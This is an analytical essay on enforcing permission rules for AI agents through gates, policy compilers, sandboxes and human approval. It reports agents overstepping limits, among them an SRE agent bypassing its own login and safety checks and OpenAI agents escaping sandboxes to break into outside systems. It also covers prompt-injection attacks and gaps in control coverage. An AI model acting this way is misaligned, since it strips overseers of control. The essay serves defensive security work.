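| Connection without permission checks | 18 | 25 |
| Partial checks, operator approves every request | 11 | 24 |
| Partial checks, operator declines high-risk requests | 3 | 14 |
| Central runtime, all eight invariants | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway and service, all eight invariants | 0 | 25 |

The two complete systems performed identically. The partial set-up had a text scanner, an ownership check and approval prompts, but it left some ways in unchecked, and no choice by the operator made up for that. It also refused one legitimate request from someone who had permission to read another user's note, because it checked only ownership.

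Liu then removed individual checks from the central runtime. Six attacks succeeded without the check that matches each call to a permission. Removing some other checks changed nothing in the main test because a later check caught the same attack, but separate tests showed that most of those checks mattered too.

Liu designed the attacks around the same eight invariants, which makes the perfect scores less impressive and means they can't show that eight are enough. The scores do support the narrower conclusion that a team doesn't have to route everything through one component, as long as every entry point has its check. The central runtime used an additional 7.7 MB of memory after 1,000 tasks, compared with an additional 0.7 MB for the divided system, because it keeps a fuller record of each task. Both systems added well under a millisecond to copying a file.

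### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a commercial agent that investigates and repairs problems in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal explain how four early incidents, none involving an attacker, led them to rebuild it.

In one incident, the agent's access token for GitHub expired. It read the source code of its own harness to learn how login worked, persuaded a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later. In another, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free public text-recognition site. In a third, it copied a customer's password into its long-term memory, with a note never to use it. In the fourth, the agent was supposed to shut down a virtual machine only after five safety checks. The logging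 service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machine down.

The new design puts the controls where the agent can't reach them. Code that the model writes runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from the harness. Programs inside the virtual machine never hold a real credential. They receive a placeholder, and a proxy outside exchanges it for a credential that works for one call, one destination and one operation. If the agent tries to log in to GitHub on its own again, it won't find the login code or a token to copy. The agent also can't do anything its user isn't allowed to do.

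Under the current rule for production systems, the agent can read without asking, a person must approve each change, and deletions are blocked. This would have put a person between the agent and the virtual machine, but it relies on that person paying attention, and Anthropic's hired testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Mehta and Agarwal also object that an operator who has to approve every step is still doing the work "one click at a time". They are building a guard that judges the risk of each change and lets the safer ones through. Deciding which changes need approval would then depend again on a judgement that can be wrong, which the current rule avoids.

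The protection a customer gets depends on the settings. The engineers describe an agent whose outgoing connections are forbidden by default, but Microsoft's network documentation lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode and advises using it only for short-lived tests without sensitive data. The product's security overview also describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes under its own identity instead of waiting for approval. Microsoft has published no figures on how often the layers stop a harmful action, so the case for them is based on the design and the four incidents.

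In October 2026, Microsoft announced a related feature for agents in general. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) describes permissions that cover only an approved task and can shrink or expire as the task changes.

### The price of refusing

Enforcement doesn't have to block legitimate work. The gate can check the rule "users read only their own invoices" exactly, so it refuses Bob without ever refusing Alice. Legitimate work is blocked when the enforceable rule is stricter than the intended one, as with the AgentDojo policies.

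Liu measured this with live models. He gave each agent permission for exactly the changes in the benchmark's reference solution, which is about as strict as a policy can be. In a test with three recent small models and no attack, agents without controls completed 68 of 69 tasks, while agents under the two complete systems completed 60 of 68 and 59 of 67. Of the 241 changes refused across all his live tests, 219 differed from the reference in substance, such as the time of a meeting, rather than just in spelling or format. Only one was clearly equivalent. A user might still have accepted some of those differences.

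The same three models never attempted the attacker's goal, even without any controls, so in that test enforcement blocked some legitimate tasks and stopped no attacks. In an earlier test, though, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out the attacker's goal four times without controls, and both systems blocked every such call it made. A company choosing a monitor has to weigh the everyday loss of some legitimate tasks against a rare attack that may do far more damage. That loss could easily be worth accepting to prevent a customer database leak, but not to prevent a wrongly booked meeting room.

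A better model reduces this drawback because it proposes fewer forbidden actions and copes better when one is refused. In one of the airline tasks, the same gate kept blocking gpt-4o-mini, which never found a permitted alternative. The gate prevented the damage, but the model failed all five attempts and the customer got no help.

Mehta and Agarwal argue that relying on better models alone makes mistakes rarer, but each one still causes just as much damage, because the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Enforcement limits that reach but doesn't improve what the agent does within it. If the invoice company allows refunds of up to $50, a gate can stop a $5,000 refund, but it will let through every undeserved refund of $49.

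## Can a model write the rules that are enforced?

A gate can stop a $5,000 refund only if someone has written the $50 limit into a rule. Turning a whole staff handbook into rules is slow. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the security community spent about five years developing practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. A language model can write a first version cheaply. *NOMOS* reports an experiment in which a commercial model turned an airline's written policy into rules for about a dollar.

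The gate will also enforce the model's mistakes. Suppose the invoice company's handbook requires customers to log in before they do anything, and the model turns this into a rule that blocks every page, including the login page, for visitors who haven't logged in. A new employee would understand that the requirement doesn't apply to the login page, but the gate applies the rule as written, so nobody can log in until someone edits the rule.

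### Four passes, one of them a model

*NOMOS* reports almost exactly this fault. It is an October 2026 preprint by three researchers at a company called Corners, and it describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. The compiler works in four passes:

1. *Parse.* A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. *Extract.* A language model reads each clause and proposes rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to pick the condition from a list that people prepared in advance, and each condition comes with a short program that tests it. The model goes through the policy five times.
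3. *Resolve.* A program compares each proposed rule with the list of tools and repairs or rejects the ones that can't work. It then keeps the rules that most of the five readings agree on.
4. *Materialize.* A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` while the reservation is in basic economy. The fixed form of the rules prevents one kind of mistake. When the model could write rules freely, it wrote some that blocked what the policy allowed.

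The model was a small open one, Gemma 4 26B. The third pass found these faults in its proposals:

| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires confirmation for read-only lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Tests an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Waits for something that no tool can bring about | 5 | 0 |
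| Covers "all tools" and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The retail policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model's rule blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the only two that can authenticate anyone, which look customers up by email or by name and zip code. The compiler removed those two from the rule, using a table of the tools that can change each condition. In the airline policy, the model applied the confirmation requirement to eight read-only tools, so a customer would have had to say "yes" before the agent could check a flight's status.

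A mistake that the model repeats in all five readings counts five times in these percentages, so they don't mean that a third of the airline's distinct rules were faulty. To better show how much the checks help, another test processed one fixed set of proposals with the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked. When the researchers switched off only the check for self-blocking rules, the retail deadlock survived the majority vote, presumably because the model had made the same mistake in most of its readings.

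A stronger model doesn't remove the need for checks. The commercial model also proposed rules that tested arguments their tools didn't have. One of its rules required airline customers to be authenticated, but the airline's agent has no tool for authenticating anyone, so the rule would have blocked every call.

Some rules pass all these checks and are still wrong. A telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that blocks payment requests when the bill is overdue. To find such errors, the compiler replays recorded conversations of an agent without a gate and counts how often each rule would have refused a call in conversations that ended well. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded a tool that reconnects a customer's line, where it would have refused none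 of 44 calls, and the researchers kept it there.

A rule can also fail by never blocking anything. In a test with an office assistant, the model wrote a rule to block emails to unknown people, but the rule's condition checked an argument called `recipient`. The email tool's argument is named `recipients`, so the condition was never true. Five of the six links between rules and tools failed this way, and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3% without any gate. Anyone who skimmed the rules would have thought they covered email. After the researchers added a check for this fault and recompiled the policy, no attack succeeded.

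### Fewer violations and less work done

The researchers tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench with the same small model as the agent. They scored every change to data against a separate set of handwritten rules, so that the gate wasn't judged by its own. In the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke one of these handwritten rules fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent also made a third as many changes, because the gate refused many of those it attempted. Even so, the share of airline tasks it passed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%, while retail success hardly changed.

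The size of the improvement depends heavily on how one sentence is interpreted. The airline policy requires an explicit "yes" before "any actions that update the booking database". If a customer says yes to a list of three changes, that could permit all three or only the next one. The researchers assumed it permits only the next one. If one "yes" covers the whole list, the violation rates without a gate are much lower, at 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, compared with 2.6% and 5.3% with the gate. The gate helps on either reading, but in retail the improvement shrinks from 24 percentage points to eight.

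The strict reading can also block an action the customer has confirmed. In one conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate blocked it because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent gave up and transferred the customer to a human.

Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One of these clauses specifies which card may receive a refund. A rule file alone doesn't show which handbook sentences are missing from it. But each rule includes the sentence it came from, so a program could list the sentences that produced no rule, and a person could decide which of them matter.

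The gate's effect on legitimate work varied far more in the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. It has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one page for each of its four sets of tasks and compiled that:

| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Tasks completed when nobody attacks, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
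| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

Most of these rules let the agent act only on targets that the user has named. People usually name the hotel they want to book, but a typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted. The agent finds that link by reading a message, which is also where it would find an attacker's link. The rule can't distinguish the two, so the gate blocked nearly all the Slack work. The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance.

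In eight of the 288 banking attacks, the agent sent the payment that the attacker's text had ordered to someone already in the customer's transaction history. The rule allows such payments, and the benchmark still counts zero successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker.

All these figures come from Corners, the company that makes the compiler, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Corners has published the rules and the scoring rules but is not releasing the compiler or the gate. The reported faults in the proposals are easier to trust than the violation rates, because a reader can see why a rule that blocks its own login tools can't work.

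### A new policy for every task

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the rules from the user's request instead of a handbook. If Alice asks an agent to summarise her unread emails, the model writes a policy that allows only reading emails. A deterministic check then blocks every tool call the policy doesn't allow.

The agent may find out halfway through that it needs more, for instance when Alice asks it to work through a to-do list in an email, the kind of task that CaMeL handles badly. So the model proposes a new policy after informative tool results, and at that point an attacker's text may influence what it writes. Progent therefore doesn't let the model decide whether the new policy takes effect. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ replaces *P* automatically only if

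*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula or establishes that there are none, searches for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* forbids. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. An attacker who fools the model can therefore make it ask for more permissions but can't make it take them.

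On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Automatic approval removes Progent's guarantee, so the result shows only that the model wrote good policies. The first policy, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

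*NOMOS* includes a rerun of Progent on the banking tasks with Gemma 4 26B in both roles:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the gate, because the gate's makers ran the comparison and had written the banking policy themselves, while Progent had to rely on a small model to write its policies. With only 16 tasks, the difference in the last column could be due to chance.

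Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month" or to pay the bill in a particular file. Neither request contains an account number, so a policy written from the request can't contain the right one. The model can either leave payments out of the policy, so that the agent can't pay the bill unless the policy is expanded, or allow payments to any account.

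The solver doesn't help in the second case. Once the agent has read the bill, the model can replace "any account" with the account number it found there. This narrows the rule, so it takes effect without approval, even if an attacker wrote the number into the bill. In the first case the change expands the rule, so the user sees it but has to notice that the account number is wrong.

The NOMOS gate stopped these attacks because its rule comes from the bank's policy and doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. The rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. But the genuine bill's account number also appears only in the file, so the gate blocks that payment too. To pay the bill safely, the system would need a trustworthy source for the account number, such as a list of registered suppliers, which no rule-writing model can supply.

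### What a program can verify about a policy

Policies are short and use a small vocabulary, so programs can answer questions about them that would be hopeless for an ordinary program. Amazon designed a policy language with this in mind, which *Cedar* (2024) presents. In Cedar, the ownership rule looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"readInvoice",
  resource
)
when { resource.customer == principal };
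```

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar refuses a request unless at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does. It ignores a rule that causes an error. Ignoring a broken `permit` is safe, but a broken `forbid` silently stops blocking requests, so a team should test its `forbid` rules with particular care.

Cedar can translate two sets of rules into formulas and use a solver to look for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If there is none, the two sets are equivalent. Suppose a model tidies up the company's 40 rules and leaves a `permit` without its `when` line. The solver would return a request like Bob reading invoice 1042, which is much easier to judge than 40 rewritten rules. *NOMOS* mentions that Cedar's analyser can also find rules that contradict each other or can never apply. FORGE offers similar checks for its Datalog policies.

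Comparing single requests isn't enough when a violation takes several steps. An agent might copy a confidential inventory into a harmless-looking report and upload the report later. Tether, a coding-agent monitor from researchers at Google and two universities, attaches labels such as "public" or "secret" to files and passes the labels on when data moves. Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven statements about the 24-rule policy used in its experiments, including that secret data never leaves the local network.

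Such a proof works like the loop invariant for the digit-reversing function, so it covers runs of any length. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. A model had also drafted the policy over many rounds. In each round, the researchers ran the draft on recorded agent sessions and checked that the seven statements still held. This let the model loosen a rule that blocked too much without an unnoticed loss of protection.

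They also gave the finished policy, word for word, to Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier that uses a language model to judge commands. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in the comparison, while auto mode blocked 89.2%. On harmless sessions, Tether raised a false alarm 4.7% of the time and auto mode 3.5%. The comparison includes only attacks that Tether can observe completely, and the researchers had refined the policy on the same benchmarks, so the perfect score overstates Tether's performance. But the results suggest that good rules lose some of their value when a model is asked to apply them.

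### What no program can verify

The proof about secret data protects only files labelled "secret". If nobody has labelled the customer list, it can still leak even though the theorem holds. Tether's rules also don't stop an agent from writing a malicious change into a file it is allowed to edit. A solver has access only to the written policy, so it can't determine whether that policy captures what people meant.

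A second formal version written by a person may not help either. The rule that basic economy flights can't be modified also blocks customers who only want a better cabin on the same flights, although another clause of the airline's policy permits this. *NOMOS* made the same mistake in its handwritten scoring rules, which agreed with all 228 of the gate's refusals. The researchers discovered the error only after a different model read the refused calls alongside the full policy and objected, and they checked its objections against the records. That model was wrong in many other cases, so it was useful for raising questions but would have been a poor judge.

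### Who should approve the rules

The person responsible for the original sentence should approve the rule, because the open question is what the rule was supposed to mean. At the invoice company, the head of billing can say whether one "yes" covers three changes, unlike the programmer who installs the gate. The head of billing probably doesn't read Cedar, but can read the handbook's sentence beside a few concrete consequences, such as "Bob may now read invoice 1042" or "this rule would have refused 47 of last month's 49 payment requests". A standing policy needs this review only when it changes, so the reviewer can take an hour over it.

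A policy for a single task can't wait for the head of billing to approve it, and only the user knows what the request meant, so the user would have to approve any expansion. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions, so the user wouldn't have to answer questions constantly. But the people who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test would probably approve a dangerous expansion too. Shi and colleagues concede that such mistakes can undo the protection.

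For this reason, Progent also lets a company write fixed policies by hand, which apply before the generated one. A generated policy can never permit what a fixed one forbids. But in the paper's algorithm, the generated policy decides every call that the fixed policy doesn't mention, so the paper's claim that the combination allows nothing outside the fixed policy doesn't follow. A company that wants to rule out payments above $50 therefore has to forbid them explicitly, not just list smaller payments as allowed.

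The agent must not be able to change the rules it runs under. If it can write to the policy file, it can remove any rule that blocks it, and an agent told to finish a job has a reason to do so. An attacker's text can also suggest the edit. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof covers the rules as much as the code, and Tether's proofs explicitly assume that the agent can't alter either. The same model can write the rules and later work under them, as GPT-4o did in Progent's experiments, but the running agent's account must not be able to save a new version, and any change it proposes must go through the same review as anyone else's.

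The facts that the rules check need the same protection. The NOMOS gate relies on tool results and the user's own messages, not the agent's claims. But its banking rule relies on the transaction history, and *NOMOS* warns that an attacker could get onto the list of known accounts by first sending the victim a small payment. In the invoice service, an agent that can edit the `customer` field can make Bob the owner of invoice 1042 without changing the policy. The gate will then apply the policy correctly and let him read the invoice.

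## How does enforcement outside the model fail?

Suppose the invoice company's gate works perfectly. It compares the owner of invoice 1042 with the current user and refuses Bob every time. Bob can still get the invoice if the agent is able to run a script that queries the database directly, because the gate checks only tool calls. A guarantee therefore has the form

*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ ⇒ *I*,

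where *I* is the invariant, the *A*s are assumptions and ∧ means "and". If one assumption is false, the invariant may still happen to hold, but nothing ensures it. Each of the usual assumptions has a documented failure:

| Assumption | A case where it was false |
|---|---|
| The rule expresses what people meant | A compiled telecom rule blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only ones that should get them |
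| Every action passes a check | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service |
| The rule in force is the rule somebody wrote | Changes to GitHub Copilot policies didn't reach some companies' users |
| The agent can't change its own rules | The coding agent Amp could edit its settings file |
| The checking software has no bugs | Concordat accepted negative budgets |
| The surroundings are set up as planned | A test of Google's Gemini had internet access by mistake |
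| People read what they approve | Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw |
| A broken check refuses the action | GitLab by default runs a job without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start |

### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper first published in May 2026 by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, defends enforcement outside the model but openly acknowledges most of these assumptions. It assumes nothing about how the model behaves, so the monitor must stop a forbidden action whether an attacker has fooled the model, the model has made a mistake, or the model is pursuing a goal of its own. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the monitor. Any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system must safely handle any request from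 a hostile program.

The paper then classifies eleven attacks on real products by the security principles they violated:

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Nobody can hijack the monitor or its policy | 2 |
| Complete mediation | Every request passes the monitor | 3 |
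| Secure information flow | Private data doesn't reach untrusted places, even indirectly | 11 |
| Allowing for human weakness | The design expects users, administrators and programmers to make mistakes | 2 |

The paper's discussion of the individual attacks doesn't always match its table, so most of these counts could be off by one. The counts also don't measure how common each failure is, because ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher's blog, Embrace The Red, which is also listed as an affiliation on the paper. A category that fits every attack also doesn't help a team decide what to fix first.

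The individual cases are more useful because several of these products already had some protection. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had exempted a network diagnostic command that could also send data. Text hidden in a code file could therefore make the agent leak a developer's secret keys. Amp's agent could edit the file that listed which commands could run without approval. ChatGPT's memory feature was meant to store a user's preferences, but it also accepted instructions from an untrusted document, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker's server.

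Enforcement was incomplete in all three cases, and a stricter rule would have helped. But the paper concedes that enforcing a rule doesn't show that the rule captures what people intended. To state the goal in symbols, let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the decision that the natural-language rule gives on action *a* when the system is in state *s*, and let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the formal policy's decision. The translation is correct if

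*N*(*s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*, *a*)

for every action and every state the system can reach. A program can compute *P*. It can't compute *N*, because *N* sometimes has no single value. The airline's policy doesn't settle whether one "yes" covers three changes, for example, and a rule against sharing "sensitive" data means nothing to a program until someone lists what is sensitive. The paper concludes that any automatic comparison of the two will itself be right only with some probability. A monitor can make it certain that the agent obeys *P*, but the step from *N* to *P* stays uncertain, and the paper calls this an open research problem.

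### Fifteen ways to act

Complete mediation is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy for an agent that can run code. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. One is the ordinary call to a remote tool, which most gateways inspect. But the agent can also call a tool on its own machine, run a shell command or open a network connection from its own code. It can start a process that keeps running after the call that started it ends, or schedule a job with the operating system.

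A control can check only actions that pass through the point where it is installed. To measure this, the researchers replayed 15 fixed actions through several set-ups, without a model, so that every run was the same. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or used the network directly. A separate sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the controls' own logs.

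| Where the control sits | Paths it should check (of 15) | Test actions it checked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | Only the remote tool calls |
| Gateway for remote and local tool calls, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | 7, and 2 more blocked |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 7 |
| The same, with a gateway in front | 5 | 7 |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 | 7 |

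The middle column leaves out paths where the result depends on how a company installs the control. Putting a gateway in front of the permission system added no coverage, because only remote tool calls pass through the gateway and the permission system already checks those. The other eight actions took effect unchecked.

The kernel control, a research system called ActPlane, also checked seven actions, but different ones. It missed all the tool calls but checked every other action except one network message of a type it didn't monitor. ActPlane and a permission system together should therefore check 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody has tested this. A kernel control could in principle check much more than ActPlane did, because ActPlane monitors only the operations its developers wrote hooks for.

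The kernel offers the most complete control, but it works with files and network addresses, while people write rules about customers and invoices. The position paper calls this mismatch a semantic gap. The kernel can record that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool call or customer conversation led to it. It could keep the agent away from the file that holds the invoice table, but it couldn't distinguish Alice's rows from Bob's.

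The measurements cover only four of the 15 paths, and Toyoda and colleagues derived the rest of the middle column by analysis. They drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models, and it could be incomplete. An action that passes a gate with the rule "allow everything" would count as "checked", so the label doesn't mean that the control decided correctly.

None of the set-ups puts the check at the resource it protects. PostgreSQL, by contrast, applies its row policy whether the query came from a tool call, a script or a scheduled job, provided the agent has no credentials for a more powerful account. The number of paths therefore matters less when they all reach the protected data through one checked point. It matters much more for a rule such as "customer data never leaves the company", because the company has to check every way the data could leave.

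### Rules that are written but not applied

A reviewer can find a policy file correct and still be wrong about what the software does. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, provides several examples, because companies set its rules centrally while developers use it through different programs.

In February 2026, changes to Copilot's policies stopped reaching some business customers. According to GitHub's status notice (2026), models that an administrator had just enabled might not appear. This was harmless, but the same delay in a prohibition would let people keep using a model that the administrator had just switched off. GitHub fixed how changes are distributed, added tests, and set up an alert for backlogs.

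Other gaps came from programs that a rule didn't cover yet. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced on 17 June that administrators could stop developers from switching off permission prompts in the command-line tool and the VS Code editor. The Copilot app and the cloud agent came under these central settings only on 27 July, when GitHub (2026) warned that "any client that sits outside your policy is a gap". GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) reports that rules excluding sensitive files from Copilot's context became generally available in the app and the command-line tool in September. An administrator who wrote such a rule earlier could easily have assumed it applied everywhere.

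Timing causes smaller gaps in enforcement. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that Copilot fetches the central settings when a user signs in and refreshes them every hour, so a new restriction can take up to an hour to reach someone who is already working. Every setting in the file is optional, so misspelling the name of a restriction may look the same as leaving it out, unless the software reports names it doesn't recognise.

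Good defaults limit the damage from a missing rule. Under a policy that GitHub began to enforce in August, models that nobody has configured follow a company-wide setting, and open-weight models and models that require data retention are off unless someone enables them (GitHub, *Global model policy generally available*, 2026). If someone forgets to write a rule for a model that is off by default, a developer who can't use it will complain. But a default doesn't help when a rule exists and the software never receives it.

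A team can find such a fault by trying something forbidden. Before each measurement, the guardscope software attempts an action that the policy must refuse, and it starts measuring only if the action is refused and the refusal appears in the log. This precaution makes sense because ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried. A team that checked only whether the program had started might not have noticed. The invoice company could run a similar test by having one test customer request another test customer's invoice every few minutes and raising an alarm if the invoice arrives.

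### Tests that reached real systems

Some of the clearest containment failures of 2026 happened in AI companies' own tests. Google was testing Gemini's hacking abilities in a supposedly closed environment, but a configuration error gave the agent internet access, and it entered three real systems. It then recognised the mistake and stopped. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, whose company Coralogix builds controls for agents, lists the missing safeguards: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, credentials limited to the task, and an independent check before each action.

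OpenAI's incident in July was more serious because the agents got around an existing restriction. The agents were in internal training and evaluation runs, with some of the model's safeguards switched off. Each run had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the runs shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to communicate across runs and reach the internet. While pursuing their test tasks, and with no outside attacker directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

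The position paper, citing OpenAI's own report, finds violations of three principles. Mediation was incomplete because the package service could make requests to the outside world on an agent's behalf. Information flowed between runs that were supposed to be isolated because agents in different runs could write to the same service. Permission to fetch packages included permission to fetch almost anything, which violates least privilege.

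By Anderson's standard, OpenAI's package service was part of the security apparatus because it could do what the sandboxes blocked. But a package service is a large general-purpose program that nobody designed as a reference monitor, and the paper acknowledges that containment is particularly hard to build and validate when it depends on such services.

### Approving by habit

Many systems send uncertain cases to a person. According to the position paper, this may be unreliable because a user may not understand a permission prompt and may let a malicious program through. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant over time, which suggests that fatigue makes the problem worse.

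Some users switch approval prompts off altogether. One of the eleven attacks, which leaked secrets through the code editor Cursor, worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the relevant tool or for the whole agent. GitHub's June setting lets a company forbid this, but it can't ensure that developers read the prompts.

Enforcement can also fail by requiring too many approvals. Assaraf says that requiring approval for every action on production systems was the quickest way to make a control too strict, because agents couldn't do basic investigation and were nearly useless in emergencies. He recommends letting read-only queries run within an approved scope, checking reversible changes more closely, and reserving human approval for changes that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

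GitHub's "assisted" mode, generally available since 26 October, uses a language model to do some of this sorting. The model judges each command, file access or web address that the agent requests, approves the clearly safe ones and leaves the rest to the user. Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, cautions that the mode is not guaranteed to be infallible. If the model approves 95 of 100 requests, the user may well read the other five more carefully, but won't see any dangerous request among the 95.

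A company can avoid part of the problem by having a program answer the questions it can, such as whether Bob owns invoice 1042, so that the answers don't depend on someone paying attention. Human approval is better suited to cases where nobody could write the rule in advance, such as whether an unusual refund is fair, and these should be few enough for someone to think about each one.

### When the check itself breaks

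A gate can crash, lose its connection to the database or fail to start. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether the action it was supposed to check then goes ahead (failing open) or is blocked (failing closed).

Copilot's sandbox for commands on a developer's own computer fails closed. ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale* reports that if the computer can't apply the chosen restrictions, the command fails instead of running unprotected. The article also mentions a limitation that failing closed doesn't address. On Linux, the sandbox can't separately block local-network access for the shell commands and tool servers that the agent starts, although it can for the app's own operations. Nothing crashes, but the restriction doesn't exist on those paths, which is the kind of gap that guardscope looks for.

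When Copilot's assisted mode is unavailable or the company forbids it, the software goes back to asking the user about each request.

If a gate fails open, an attacker who can crash it can also choose what to send while it is down. The risk can be small when outages and attacks are unrelated. Suppose the invoice service handles a million calls a month, its gate is down for 0.1% of them, and one call in 10,000 is an attempt to read someone else's invoice. About 1,000 calls then go unchecked, and the expected number of forbidden ones among them is 0.1. That average is a poor estimate of the risk when the attacker causes the outage. If the gate fails closed, crashing it only stops the service, which the company will notice quickly.

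Stopping is sometimes worse. An agent that investigates outages needs to read system logs just when other parts of the system are failing, and blocking those reads could prolong the outage. A team could let the agent's harmless diagnostic reads fail open while its changes fail closed, as long as the team decides this in advance for each kind of action.

Even a gate that refuses correctly can leak information. Toyoda and colleagues cite an attack that extracts information from an agent's refusals. If Bob gets "forbidden" for invoice 1042 and "not found" for invoice 9999, he learns that invoice 1042 exists. The row policy avoids this leak because the database responds to Bob as if Alice's rows didn't exist.

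### Incomplete enforcement or insufficient enforcement?

The position paper argues that enforcement was missing or incomplete in each of these failures, so the remedy is to complete it. The same failures could also support the objection it answers, which is that a capable enough agent will always find a weakness in whatever confines it, so enforcement isn't enough unless the model also respects limits.

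The causes of these failures mostly support the paper. Gemini had internet access because of a configuration error, Amp could write to its own settings, and OpenAI's package service could make requests that the sandboxes were supposed to prevent. Engineers can fix each of these without changing the model. The fixes also accumulate, because permitting fewer actions never reopens one that was already forbidden, as long as the enforcement is correct and stays the same. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that earlier fixes will hold.

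There is little direct evidence, however, that a well-built monitor withstands a determined attacker. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published test in which attackers adapted to a policy-based monitor. That monitor, Progent, held up, but the test used a single attack template.

The paper's position also has a logical weakness. After any escape, someone can correctly say that enforcement was incomplete because a path lacked a check. That doesn't help an operator who has to know beforehand whether every path is covered. OpenAI had isolated its runs, but its agents found a path that its engineers had missed.

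The OpenAI case is the best evidence for the objection. Some of the model's safeguards were off, so containment depended more on the isolation, which failed without any outside attacker. In Google's case, the agent's own restraint seems to have limited the damage after the isolation failed, but the agent had already entered three systems by then.

A low rate of forbidden attempts offers less protection if the attempts are deliberate rather than accidental. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in 1% of its runs, and enforcement misses 5% of such attempts. If the two are unrelated, one run in 2,000 ends in a violation (0.01 × 0.05), and improving either the model or the enforcement lowers that rate. But a model that is trying to get around the enforcement won't stop after one refusal. If each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of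 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the same gaps in enforcement can be tolerable with one model and unacceptable with another.

The objection seems right about agents that can write and run their own code in a large network with many shared services. Nobody has shown that a company can find every path through such a network, and the gaps that remain are much less dangerous if the model doesn't search for them. That doesn't mean a model's restraint can replace the checks, because models that usually obey a rule still broke it after seeing a misleading precedent or dealing with a pushy customer.

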